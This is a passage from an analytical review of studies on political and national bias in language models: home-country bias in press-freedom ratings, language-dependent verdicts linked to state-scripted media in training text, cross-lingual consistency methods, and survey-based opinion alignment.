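The paper's numbers for home bias conflict. The text gives Mistral a bias of +2.29 towards France, while the appendix table gives −2.9 and a figure also shows the bias as negative. The numbers below are based on the tables. The conflict probably comes from using two different baselines for the expected gap. The appendix table compares a model's gap for its home country with its average gap elsewhere. But models' ratings fall further below the index for free countries, so Mistral's shortfall for France should be larger than average even if Mistral has no bias towards France.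 A fairer comparison uses the gap that the model's fitted line predicts for a country with the home country's score. In the 2024 index, China scored about 23, the Emirates 31, the United States 67 and France 79.

| Model and home country | Gap from index at home | Average gap elsewhere | Gap predicted by the model's line | Home bias relative to the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, China | +20.9 | −5.6 | +0.3 | +20.6 |
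| Gemini, United States | −10.2 | −16.8 | −20.2 | +10.0 |
| ChatGPT, United States | −11.4 | −16.8 | −18.8 | +7.4 |
| Mistral, France | −14.8 | −11.9 | −19.0 | +4.2 |
| Falcon, United Arab Emirates | +1.4 | −16.6 | +0.5 | +0.9 |

Mistral rates France further below the index than it rates the average country, but less far below than it rates other countries with presses as free as France's. That would explain the two signs. Falcon appears to favour the Emirates by 18 points if one uses its average gap, but nearly all of this disappears in the last column, because Falcon rates most countries with scores around 30 close to the index. DeepSeek's bias towards China survives either comparison. (The appendix table leaves out Qwen, for which the text gives a bias of 9.2 towards China.)

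Each of these figures rests on a single country, and models' ratings scatter widely around their lines, so a 7-point gap for the United States might be unremarkable among ChatGPT's gaps for 180 countries. In the runs with shuffled answers, Qwen also rated the United States and the Emirates more favourably than expected, though its developer is based in neither. Text that many models learn from may flatter those countries, in which case bias towards the developer's country is the wrong explanation. Shared text is a less plausible explanation for China's ratings, because DeepSeek and Qwen rated China more favourably than expected while Gemini and Falcon rated it less favourably. Name-swap tests, which give a model the same case twice with only the countries' names exchanged, can isolate favouritism better than one country's rating can.

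### Optimistic and pessimistic models

Models can differ from expert ratings in opposite directions, so the same correction would not work for all of them. Weidmann and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 53 of the questions that V-Dem asks its experts, for 171 countries in 2023. The questions call for judgement, such as whether the media are biased against the opposition. GPT-4o rated about 80% of countries lower than the experts did, by an average of 0.28 of a step on scales such as 0 to 4. Llama rated 97% of countries higher than the experts did, by an average of half a step.

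Both companies are American, and their models probably learned from much of the same text. If critical journalism in that text were enough to make a model harsh, Llama should have been harsh too. Differences in post-training may matter more, though Weidmann and colleagues did not test for causes. They also found that both models matched V-Dem almost perfectly for countries on which the experts agreed, but differed from it in opposite directions for countries on which the experts disagreed. People are more likely to need help with the second group than with countries like Denmark.

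Averaging the two models' scores reduced the difference to about 0.1 of a step, because one model's scores happened to be pessimistic and the other's optimistic. Averaging ChatGPT and Gemini on press freedom would still leave a shortfall of 17 points. Two assistants may give a user the same verdict only because they lean the same way.

Newer models have not clearly closed the gap between their ratings and the indicators. In October 2026, Denney and DiGiuseppe's *JEV versus LLMs* repeated the V-Dem exercise with GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download. It measured correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no such relationship. GPT-6 Luna averaged 0.63, the same as GPT-4o had earlier, and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.59, compared with 0.50 for Llama 3.1. The best result, 0.68, came from JEV, a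 commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text.

Correlation ignores a constant bias, so a model that rated every country 17 points too low could still have a correlation of 1. GPT-6 Luna also answered under poor conditions, giving only a number without written reasoning or web search. A larger model that gathers evidence first may do better. But the results do show that a model two years newer than GPT-4o is not automatically closer to the experts when it answers from memory.

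### Forced comparisons

Users also ask which of two countries is better, and a model can answer that without producing a score. For *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 20.3 million such questions between March and May 2025. The questions compared countries, and in a few places states, cities and neighbourhoods, on 311 qualities. Some of these concern institutions and public life, such as corruption, safety and political stability, while others are close to insults, such as which country has smellier people.

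The researchers asked the model questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" In a separate instruction, they told it to reply with only a name and added, "You have to pick one." They paired each of 197 countries with every other and asked about each pair in both orders, because the model sometimes favoured whichever name came first. This took 38,612 questions (197 × 196) for each quality. A country gained a point if the model picked it both times, lost a point if the model picked it neither time, and got nothing if the answer changed with the order. Its total could range from −196 to 196.

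Rich countries ranked highest for "smarter" and most African countries ranked lowest, with Chad last. Kerche and colleagues attribute such patterns to five overlapping biases. Availability bias favours places that English-language sources describe at length. Pattern bias ties answers to how often words occur together, averaging bias merges varied accounts into one, and trope bias repeats stereotypes. Proxy bias replaces a quality that is hard to measure with something countable, such as the amount of venture capital for "entrepreneurial spirit". Models may well judge corruption in the same way, using a country's published rank in place of what its officials do.

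Kerche and colleagues did not test whether the rankings were accurate. They left comparisons with existing indices for later papers, and no index could show which country is smarter. The rankings therefore don't fully support the title of the University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026). To show that a model amplifies a difference between countries, researchers would have to measure the difference and then show that the model exaggerates it.

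Forced choice also differs from ordinary use. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT through its normal interface for the best country in the world, it wrote a long answer with several criteria and countries, though the countries were all rich and mostly Western. The researchers defend forced choice on the grounds that people do ask blunt comparative questions and also use the model through software built on it. This is a fair defence for software that needs a one-word answer, but a weaker one for chats, where people rarely forbid the model to explain itself. The researchers acknowledge that their instruction suppresses nuance and may also suppress the effects of efforts to reduce bias.

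The instruction also hides how strong a preference is. They set the model's randomness low, so a model that only slightly prefers Germany will pick it almost every time, and Germany earns the same point as it would if the preference were overwhelming. The choices were also sometimes inconsistent. In their tests, a model could pick A over B and B over C but not A over C, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it has a single internal ranking.

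About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. Ties and refusals were most common for questions about ugliness or stupidity and rarest for questions about matters such as safety, corruption and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that human feedback in post-training taught the model to avoid insulting people but not to avoid judging societies. They cannot confirm this because OpenAI does not publish the details. If they are right, the model's tendency to call one state more corrupt than another reflects what raters found offensive and is little evidence of how much the model knows.

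### Recall or assessment

A model's ratings may closely match an index because the model drew on information about the country's courts, or because it repeated the index, which appears all over the web and so probably in the training text. The ratings would look the same in both cases. Because of this circularity, a benchmark that a model has already seen cannot show whether the model can assess a country.

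In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to score the power of the state and the power of society in twelve countries, decade by decade, from 0 to 10. The framework comes from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty depends on a balance between these two powers. For each decade, a model listed the main events and trends before giving its scores. Songhori compared the scores for society with V-Dem's index of civil society.

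Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.89 with V-Dem's for China and 0.87 for France. These figures overstate the agreement, because two series that both trend upwards over two centuries will correlate even if they disagree about every decade. When Songhori compared the changes from one decade to the next, the correlation fell to 0.66 for China, 0.40 for France and 0.17 for Chile. Comparing changes does not rule out circularity, since V-Dem publishes its historical scores and a model could have learned the changes from them. Songhori therefore treats the match as consistency with expert opinion rather than as accuracy.

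To prevent GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 from repeating scores in their training data, Weidmann and colleagues used V-Dem's 2023 scores, which came out after that data ended. But the 2022 scores could still have been in the training data, and most countries change little in a year, so a model that repeated the old scores would still do well. Denney and DiGiuseppe found that every model they tested did worse on scores that had changed since the previous year. Repeating old scores would produce this result, but so would the difficulty of rating a country during an upheaval.

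However, recall cannot fully explain the models' ratings. The developers of GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B trained them after the 2023 scores were public, and a model that had memorised those scores would have had a correlation near 1 instead of about 0.6. On press freedom, a model that recited the index would have had no shortfall. Reporters Without Borders does not publish countries' scores on individual questions, so the models in that study had no published answers to memorise. Models more likely retain a country's general reputation, which the indices help shape.

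Songhori proposes two ways to separate recall from assessment. One is to skip the step in which the model lists events. If the scores stay the same, the events probably had little effect on them. The other is to give the model an invented history. A researcher could ask it to rate Norway's courts as described in a detailed file in which the government dismisses three judges after rulings against a ministry, then repeat the test with a version in which the judges retire normally. A model that assesses the file should rate the courts lower in the first version, while one that recalls Norway's reputation will rate them highly in both.

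Researchers could run a similar test by writing new imaginary countries, like those V-Dem gives its experts, for experts and models to rate side by side. Removing the name from a real country's file is less reliable, because a model may identify the country from its details. The most demanding test would use events from after a model's training. Researchers would supply court records and news reports from the year being rated, collect the model's ratings before V-Dem published its own, and check only the countries whose V-Dem scores then changed.

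Models could soon influence the experts' scores too, which would be another source of circularity. Maerz and Weidmann, in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, propose that models write background notes with references for V-Dem's experts, who currently give scores without recording the facts behind them. The references would let experts check the notes and readers see the basis for a score. But experts who read the same notes may make the same mistakes, and a later study would count the resulting agreement between experts and models as accuracy. V-Dem could guard against this by having some of its experts rate each country without the notes.

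## How the language of the question changes the verdict

Loaiza and colleagues suspected that models rate free countries harshly because the training text contains so much critical journalism about those countries, but they did not examine any training text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does examine it, and reports six studies of how governments that control the press at home affect what models write. If a government scripts much of the news in its national language, a model that learned from that news may judge the government more kindly in that language than in English. A student in Toronto who asks about China's courts in English could then get a different verdict from her grandmother in Chengdu, who asks the same assistant the same question in Chinese.

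### State-scripted news in the training text

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues began with CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models. They compared its 189 million Chinese-language documents with two sets of articles. One held about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other held about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought". A web page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. (Just above the cut-off, one research assistant saw signs of copying in 86% of sampled pairs and another in 95%.)

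About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched state articles. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, while pages about football and the weather stayed near the overall rate. Most matching pages shared only some passages with state articles, and only 12% came from a known government or news site. The rest repeated official wording from elsewhere, so a match doesn't mean that the state wrote the page.

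*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' summary in Good Authority, describes state-produced news as 41 times more common in such data than Chinese-language Wikipedia. This ratio compares pages that share wording with state articles to pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text the same way they had searched for state text, the ratio fell to 12, which is still large.

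Next the researchers checked whether commercial models had learned from this text. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles, gave each model the first ten words and looked for a near copy of the other ten. GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models had probably seen the state phrases in training rather than guessed them from the formulaic style of official prose, because the researchers estimated that these phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones.

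*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to four times as much. Their program then looked for the missing words anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply gave it more places to find a match.

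### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether scripted news in the training text affects a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued pre-training Llama 2, an older Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One copy learned from scripted news, another from state-controlled but unscripted news on similar topics, and a third from ordinary Chinese web pages that did not match the state articles. All copies then went through the same post-training in English. The researchers asked each copy, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy.

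| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, it is a unitary state under the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a "hybrid" political system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy that "fully reflects people's democracy" |

Training on ordinary Chinese web pages did not change the model's verdict, so learning more Chinese was not enough. Training on scripted news reversed the verdict and also introduced a new standard, because "people's democracy" is a thick concept that includes criteria for what makes a state democratic.

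The table shows one reply per version, which the researchers chose as an illustration. They also used 144 questions about China, with GPT-4o as the grader. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version's answers were graded more favourable to China's government than the original's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text shifted answers in the same direction, but less. Scripted news also shifted answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, whose writing overlaps with Chinese.

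Llama was trained on the scripted news last, and recent text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. A commercial model's training data mixes such news with trillions of other words. The experiment shows that scripted news can change a verdict, but not how much it has changed ChatGPT's verdicts.

### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 70 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, in both Chinese and English. They translated each pair of answers into one language so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which language each question was asked in. The research assistants found the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions on other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more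 positive about everything in Chinese.

The 75.3% measures how often raters picked the Chinese answer as more favourable, not how much more favourable it was. If the verdict flipped on half the questions and the answers to the rest were equally favourable, raters would pick the Chinese answer every time on the first group and half the time on the second, for a total of 75%. A faint difference in tone on every question could produce a figure close to 100%.

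When models did the grading instead of people, the share ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. GPT-4o also showed a bigger gap than GPT-3.5. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Real questions from ChatGPT users and from Chinese question-and-answer sites gave similar results. In a sample of political requests that users sent to ChatGPT in Chinese, half were for text such as school essays and work documents, so slanted wording can reach readers who never used the assistant.

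The last of the six studies covers 37 other countries, including Denmark, Hungary, Vietnam and Turkmenistan. At least 70% of the world's speakers of each country's national language live in that country, so its media are a likely source of the models' training text in that language. The researchers asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language. The lower a country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable than the answer in English. Where the press was freest, the answers in the two languages differed little, or those in the national language were slightly harsher. The trend disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages.

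This supports Loaiza and colleagues' suspicion about training text better than their own data did. It is still a correlation, and people can write favorably about a government because they like it. The study also uses the English answer as its baseline without checking whether it is true. If a model judges Turkmenistan's government more favorably in Turkmen than in English, at least one answer is wrong, but the comparison cannot show which.

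Waight and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of state influence misses most of its indirect effects, and that nobody can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one trained without state media. They accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best explains all six. The argument is strong for China, where they tested each step from state media scripts to the models' answers, but they tested only the last step for the other 37 countries. They have no evidence that governments have deliberately influenced models in the past, though they expect governments to try.

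The article was in review for almost a year and a half. Companies had retired most of the models by then, so the team reran the studies on newer ones. All nine models in *Model Audit*, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered more favourably about China in Chinese than in English. The link with press freedom also held in *Cross-National Audit*. The researchers mostly used a panel of six model graders and dropped every question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the cross-national questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so DeepSeek's results cover a narrower set of questions and probably miss some of the most sensitive ones.

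### How much depends on language and how much on wording

Measuring how much language affects an answer relative to other factors, such as the choice of model or the phrasing of the question, takes more than a comparison of two languages. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) varied these factors together, using 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. For every combination, the model wrote ten passages supporting a position, ten opposing it and ten in response to a neutral request. A program trained to distinguish that model's supporting and opposing passages in that language then placed the neutral passages on a scale from −1 (opposing) to +1 (supporting). The paper calls their average position the neutral point. If a model's neutral passages about democracy resemble its supporting passages more in Thai than in English, its neutral point is closer to +1 in Thai.

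Language-related differences explained 62% of the systematic variance in the neutral point, topic 26% and model-related differences 12%. But systematic variance was only 12% of the total, so language explains about 7.4% of all the variance (0.62 × 12%) and the model about 1.4%. The remaining 88% of the total arose when the same model wrote about the same topic in the same language from ten differently worded prompts. Turning off the models' randomness did not change the split, which suggests that this variation came from the wording of the prompts. A difference between one English answer and one Thai answer may therefore be mostly due to how the prompts were worded.

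Language explained 11.4% of the variance on democracy, the most of any topic, compared with 11.2% on gender and 2.8% on renewable energy, the least. The democracy prompts covered elections, human rights and the rule of law, so the finding is relevant to verdicts on institutions. But none was about a particular country, and a model's general writing about democracy may change with the language even if its verdict on Hungary does not.

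The choice of model may still matter despite the small share for models, because Amayuelas and colleagues measured each neutral point against the model's own supporting and opposing passages. If a model slanted all thirty passages towards one government, its neutral point could still sit in the middle. The same design would also hide a slant that ran through everything a model wrote in one language.

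Translation is a harder problem because one model, Claude Opus 4.7, translated all the prompt phrases. If its Thai word for "concerning" sounds slightly approving, the results for all 11 models would shift together, and the shift would look like an effect of asking in Thai. Amayuelas and colleagues estimated this risk by swapping such words for near-synonyms within a language. That moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. A bad translation would have to move the neutral point considerably more than a near-synonym does to explain the whole language effect, but it could explain some of it.

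A developer cannot correct for language by subtracting a fixed amount, because a model's answers in one language may lean one way on immigration and the other way on health care. The effect of language can also depend on political framing. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen-2.5 showed no clear language shift under neutral instructions. When told to answer as a supporter of one of five Argentine political camps, it gave different answers in Spanish and English for two of the camps.

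An assistant that answers differently in Thai has not necessarily adopted the viewpoint of people in Thailand. Amayuelas and colleagues looked for a match between such shifts and cultural values and found none beyond chance. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested 14 languages on a political compass, a chart with economic and social axes. Changing the language often moved a model's position by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but a model playing a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to that corner than to the authoritarian right in every language. Translating a survey question also does not reliably make a model answer like the public that speaks the language.

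### Questions about bribes and taxes

A language might carry its speakers' experience of institutions even if it doesn't carry their whole culture. Where officials demand bribes for every permit, people may write about paying them as a necessity, and a model could learn that attitude along with the language. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested this with six models and nine languages, from Danish to Bengali, and preregistered its predictions.

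In the first study, the models rated the acceptability of acts such as making an informal payment to an official to get a permit, in questions that named the institution openly. Across 48,128 ratings, the ratings differed between languages no more for these acts than for private dilemmas, such as deceiving someone close. The differences between languages also did not match differences in governance between the countries.

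The second study added ambiguous versions, which described the same situations without the words that would signal a failing institution. Verdicts differed more between languages on these versions than on private dilemmas (p = 0.007), but the increase was not clear for the explicit versions (p = 0.14). These two results don't establish that language matters more when the wording is ambiguous, because one comparison can be significant and another not without the two being reliably different. Powdthavee's main registered test compared the ambiguous and explicit versions directly and fell short of significance (p = 0.086).

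The link to governance is weaker still. Powdthavee combined the Corruption Perceptions Index, the World Justice Project's index and the World Press Freedom Index to measure how much the institutions associated with two languages differ. Across all 36 pairs of languages, the correlation between this difference and disagreement about the ambiguous cases was only 0.16 (p = 0.21), but it rose to 0.52 without Chinese (p = 0.03). Powdthavee has reasons for treating Chinese as an exception, including evidence that post-training pulls models' answers in Chinese towards Western values. However, he decided to exclude it after seeing the results, and he calls the analysis exploratory. Removing the language that fits worst will usually improve a correlation. Assigning one country's scores to a language is also crude. Bengali got Bangladesh's corruption score of 23, though tens of millions of its speakers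 live in India.

The null results mean that someone who asks plainly whether it is acceptable to bribe an official can expect much the same answer in Danish and Hindi. Powdthavee suspects that words such as "bribe" trigger a uniform response that models learned in post-training. This fits the results, but he did not test it directly. His findings don't contradict those of Waight and colleagues, who asked about particular governments and leaders that state media praise daily. Powdthavee asked about the conduct of citizens, and few governments promote bribery.

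### The wrong country's law

The language of a question can also mislead a model about which country the user means. A Chinese-speaking nurse in Toronto who asks about unemployment insurance may get an account of the rules in China. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short topics in English and Chinese, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", without naming a country. A bilingual annotator then labelled each of the 2,520 answers with the country whose rules it assumed.

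With no further instructions, the four American models assumed China's rules in 43% of their answers to Chinese prompts and American rules in under 1%. For English prompts, they assumed American rules 29% of the time and China's almost never. The three Chinese models assumed China's rules for 62% of Chinese prompts but only 8% of English ones. Most of the other answers stayed general or compared several countries. When Wang and Suresh demanded a single answer, the models used American rules in 74.5% of answers to English prompts and China's in 53.3% of answers to Chinese prompts. Telling the models only to answer directly and concisely did not have this effect.

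These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary conversations, where people mention a city or an employer. The guess is also reasonable, since most people who write in Chinese live in China. But it is wrong for migrants and foreign students, who may not know the local system well enough to notice. Wang and Suresh recommend that an assistant ask where the user is, or state at the start which country its answer covers. The second option takes one sentence and lets the nurse see the mistake at once.

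A model that mistakes which country a question is about can give the wrong verdict. A user in Singapore who asks in Chinese whether "the courts" can strike down a statute may get an answer about mainland China, where they cannot, and conclude that Singapore's judges have less power than they do. General tests of legal knowledge can miss this error, because the answer may be correct for the country it describes. *CrossLex* (2026), a benchmark covering 55 legal issues in China, California and Germany, therefore includes wrong options based on confusing one jurisdiction with another.

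### One answer in every language

When a question names the country, the user's language should not change the verdict. Hungary's judges and rulings are the same whether someone asks in Hungarian or Korean. Some models already come close to this. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on Swiss ballot proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages for 97.9% of the proposals, while Mistral did so for 50.0%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused 42% of the Romansh questions.

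A high consistency score alone doesn't show that a model judges well. Grok matched Qwen's 83.3% while voting no on nearly everything, and a model that always voted no would score 100%.

Developers can train a model to be more consistent across languages, but they then have to decide which language's answer it should give. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) ask a model the same question in eight languages and choose the most common answer, provided it appears in at least two languages and no other answer ties with it. They then train the model further, rewarding that answer in all eight languages. On everyday cultural questions, this raised agreement between languages by 0.07 to 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Gemma 2, for example, rose from 0.58 to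 0.66. They point out that a model with the same wrong answer in every language would count as perfectly consistent.

Voting across languages is a poor way to answer questions about courts. Each language gets one vote no matter how much text it has about the country, so a developer can change the verdict by adding or dropping languages. The votes are also not independent. Chinese scripted news shifted Llama's answers in Japanese too, so two languages may agree because the same articles influenced both.

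Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, blend the answers instead. For two languages, A and B, and with perfect translation between them, the ideal result in language A is:

new probability in A ∝ (old probability in A) × (old probability in B)^β

The sign ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. The exponent β sets how strongly B pulls on A. Language B has its own exponent, and the two must multiply to 1. Suppose a model calls a country's courts "not independent" 80% of the time in English and 30% of the time in the national language, and "independent" otherwise. The formula then gives:

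| Setting | "Not independent" in English | "Not independent" in the national language |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 30% |
| Equal pull (both exponents 1) | 63% | 63% |
| English favoured (½ for English, 2 for the national language) | 72% | 87% |
| National language favoured (2 for English, ½ for the national language) | 42% | 46% |

In the last two rows, the more likely verdict is the same across languages but its probability differs, which the method counts as consistent. That verdict flips between the two rows even though only the developer's setting has changed and the model has no new information about the courts.

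Liu and colleagues use this setting to pull languages with little training text towards dominant ones, which makes sense for general knowledge. Their method raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy outside English from 58.1% to 67.7% on a test with known answers, probably because facts that the model could recall in one language became available in others. The date of a judge's dismissal is a fact of this kind, but a verdict on judicial independence has no agreed answer to check against.

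When a model's verdict on a country depends on the language of the question, it is better not to favor any one language. An assistant can take evidence from any language, say where it comes from and apply one stated standard to it. For example, it can check a Hungarian court record and an English report on the same dismissal against each other. Always favoring English would help a Turkmen speaker if English text mentions arrests that Turkmen newspapers leave out, but it would work poorly for Denmark, where Danish reporters and lawyers write about the courts freely and in more detail than anyone does in English. Always favoring the national language would suit Denmark but could hide those arrests from the Turkmen speaker. A developer could favor the national language only where the press is free, but this would build the World Press Freedom Index into the model's verdicts, and a later study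 might mistake their agreement with the index for accuracy.

Agreement between languages can also hide a bias. Waight and colleagues note that companies could make the gap disappear by secretly translating every question, and that this would remove only "a visible symptom". DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how. In *Model Audit*, graders found its Chinese answers about China more favourable than its English ones only 59% of the time, so it looks fairly consistent. The gap is small because its English answers are already favourable, with one describing China's legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models' answers within each language as well, and there DeepSeek V4 Pro came out as the most favourable to China in both, at about 40 times the odds of the average model. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found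 that DeepSeek kept to the Chinese government's position on the relevant issues under every prompting method. (Its developer may have intended this, which is a different problem from absorbing state media by accident.)

Consistency training could even spread a bias, if the model adopts the state's version and starts giving it to English speakers too. Bilingual users and researchers could then no longer detect the bias by comparing answers across languages. A developer should therefore record the differences before training them away, and afterwards check the answers against facts. If a government has dismissed three judges after rulings against it, an answer about judicial independence should mention the dismissals in every language.

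Changing the training text deals with the cause more directly, but it is difficult. Only 12% of the matching pages in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the scripted wording in place. Filtering by wording would remove more of it, but it would also remove foreign reports that quote the government to criticise it. A model also needs some official text to explain what a government says in its own defence.

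Search could also help if the problem is what the model recalls. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same file of court records in two languages and asking for a verdict in each. If the verdicts differ without the file but match when the model has it, better documents would fix much of the problem. If they still differ with the file, the model is judging the same evidence differently in each language, and search will not help.

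## Opinion surveys as a standard for models

Researchers have also used opinion surveys as a standard for models. These surveys record what a country's people think of its institutions, while rule-of-law indicators mostly record the views of experts. Researchers ask a model the questions that pollsters ask the public and check whose answers it resembles. Opinion alignment is how closely the model's answers match those of a given population.

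### GlobalOpinionQA

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for many countries at once. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions and the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Of these, 2,203 questions come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic project. One question asks whether men make better business executives than women.

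The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, put the questions to one of the company's models and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated its similarity to each country:

similarity = (1/n) × Σ (1 − D)

The sum runs over the n questions, and D is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's answers and the public's answers to a question:

D = √( H(average) − ½ H(model) − ½ H(public) )

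Here "average" is the midpoint of the two sets of percentages. H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 when every answer is the same and highest when the answers are evenly spread. D is 0 if the model and the public answer identically and 1 if they have no answer in common.

One survey question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the midpoint between the model and the Americans is 21.3% for the economy, with an entropy of 0.747. The model's entropy is 0.103 and the Americans' is 0.978, and their average is 0.540. D is therefore √(0.747 − 0.540), or about 0.45, and the similarity is 0.55. The table also includes the Turks and Russians, and the scores for a 50/50 split between the two answers.

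| Public | Chose "a strong economy" | Similarity to the model | Similarity to a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 0.22 | 0.70 |

The coin toss scored higher than the model with all three publics. The model favored the same answer as most Americans but still lost almost half the points, because it was nearly certain and Americans were split. The measure compares distributions of answers, so a low score can mean that a model favors a different answer from the public or just that its answers are less divided.

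In one of three experiments, Durmus and colleagues asked the model the questions as written, and its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. This is unsurprising for a model that learned mostly from English text and North Americans' ratings.

The researchers then asked the model how someone from a particular country, such as China or Russia, would respond. Its answers moved towards that country's survey results, but sometimes overshot them. About 31% of Russians, and about the same share of Americans, called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. Answering as a Russian, the model gave that reply a probability of 73.9%. It gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, though 42.1% of Russians chose it.

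Finally, they translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but this did not make the model answer like speakers of those languages. When they asked in Turkish whether the government should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests, the model defended free speech, though 57% of respondents in Turkey had said it should. When they asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model sided with the majority. The question was only about Turkish opinion, but the model also judged Turkish institutions, giving as one of its reasons that Turkey's democracy is "an imperfect one".

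### From resemblance to unfairness

Durmus and colleagues make no claim about how closely a model ought to match any public. Readers of such results can easily go further, with an argument like this:

1. The model's answers resemble some publics' answers more than others'.
2. A fair model would resemble every public equally.
3. Therefore the model is unfair.

The argument holds only if the model's opinions are steady enough to compare and equal resemblance is worth having. Critics of survey-based tests have mostly disputed the first condition.

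### Do models have stable answers?

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, studied the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements include "the freer the market, the freer the people". It allows four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that gave the test to models had forced them to choose an answer. When ten models were tested without being forced, even the one that answered most often failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time, and four never picked one. When models didn't pick an option, they usually replied that they had no personal opinions, and often gave arguments for both sides.

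Forced answers depended heavily on wording. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than how it "perceives" the statements, moved its position on the political compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Its answers also changed with the format. It mostly agreed with 19 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them when it had to write something like a blog post.

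All 19 of those changes went from agreement to disagreement. If the test were like a spinning arrow, as Röttger and colleagues suggest, we would expect some to go the other way. The pattern looks more like a tendency to agree with multiple-choice statements, which people have too. Pollsters deal with it by asking about both a statement and its opposite, and researchers could do the same with models.

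Some of the instability comes from how the answers are labelled, not from politics. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and found that the models favoured particular answer labels, such as "A". After averaging over different answer orders, the researchers found that most models chose each answer about equally often. The models therefore seemed to best represent the groups whose own answers were most evenly spread. Similarly, the coin toss in the table "represents" Turkey almost perfectly because Turks split almost evenly. Most of the models tested were small or had no post-training, so the result may not apply to current assistants.

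Larger assistants have a milder form of the problem. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the replies by more than the typical difference between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" also changed models' moral choices.

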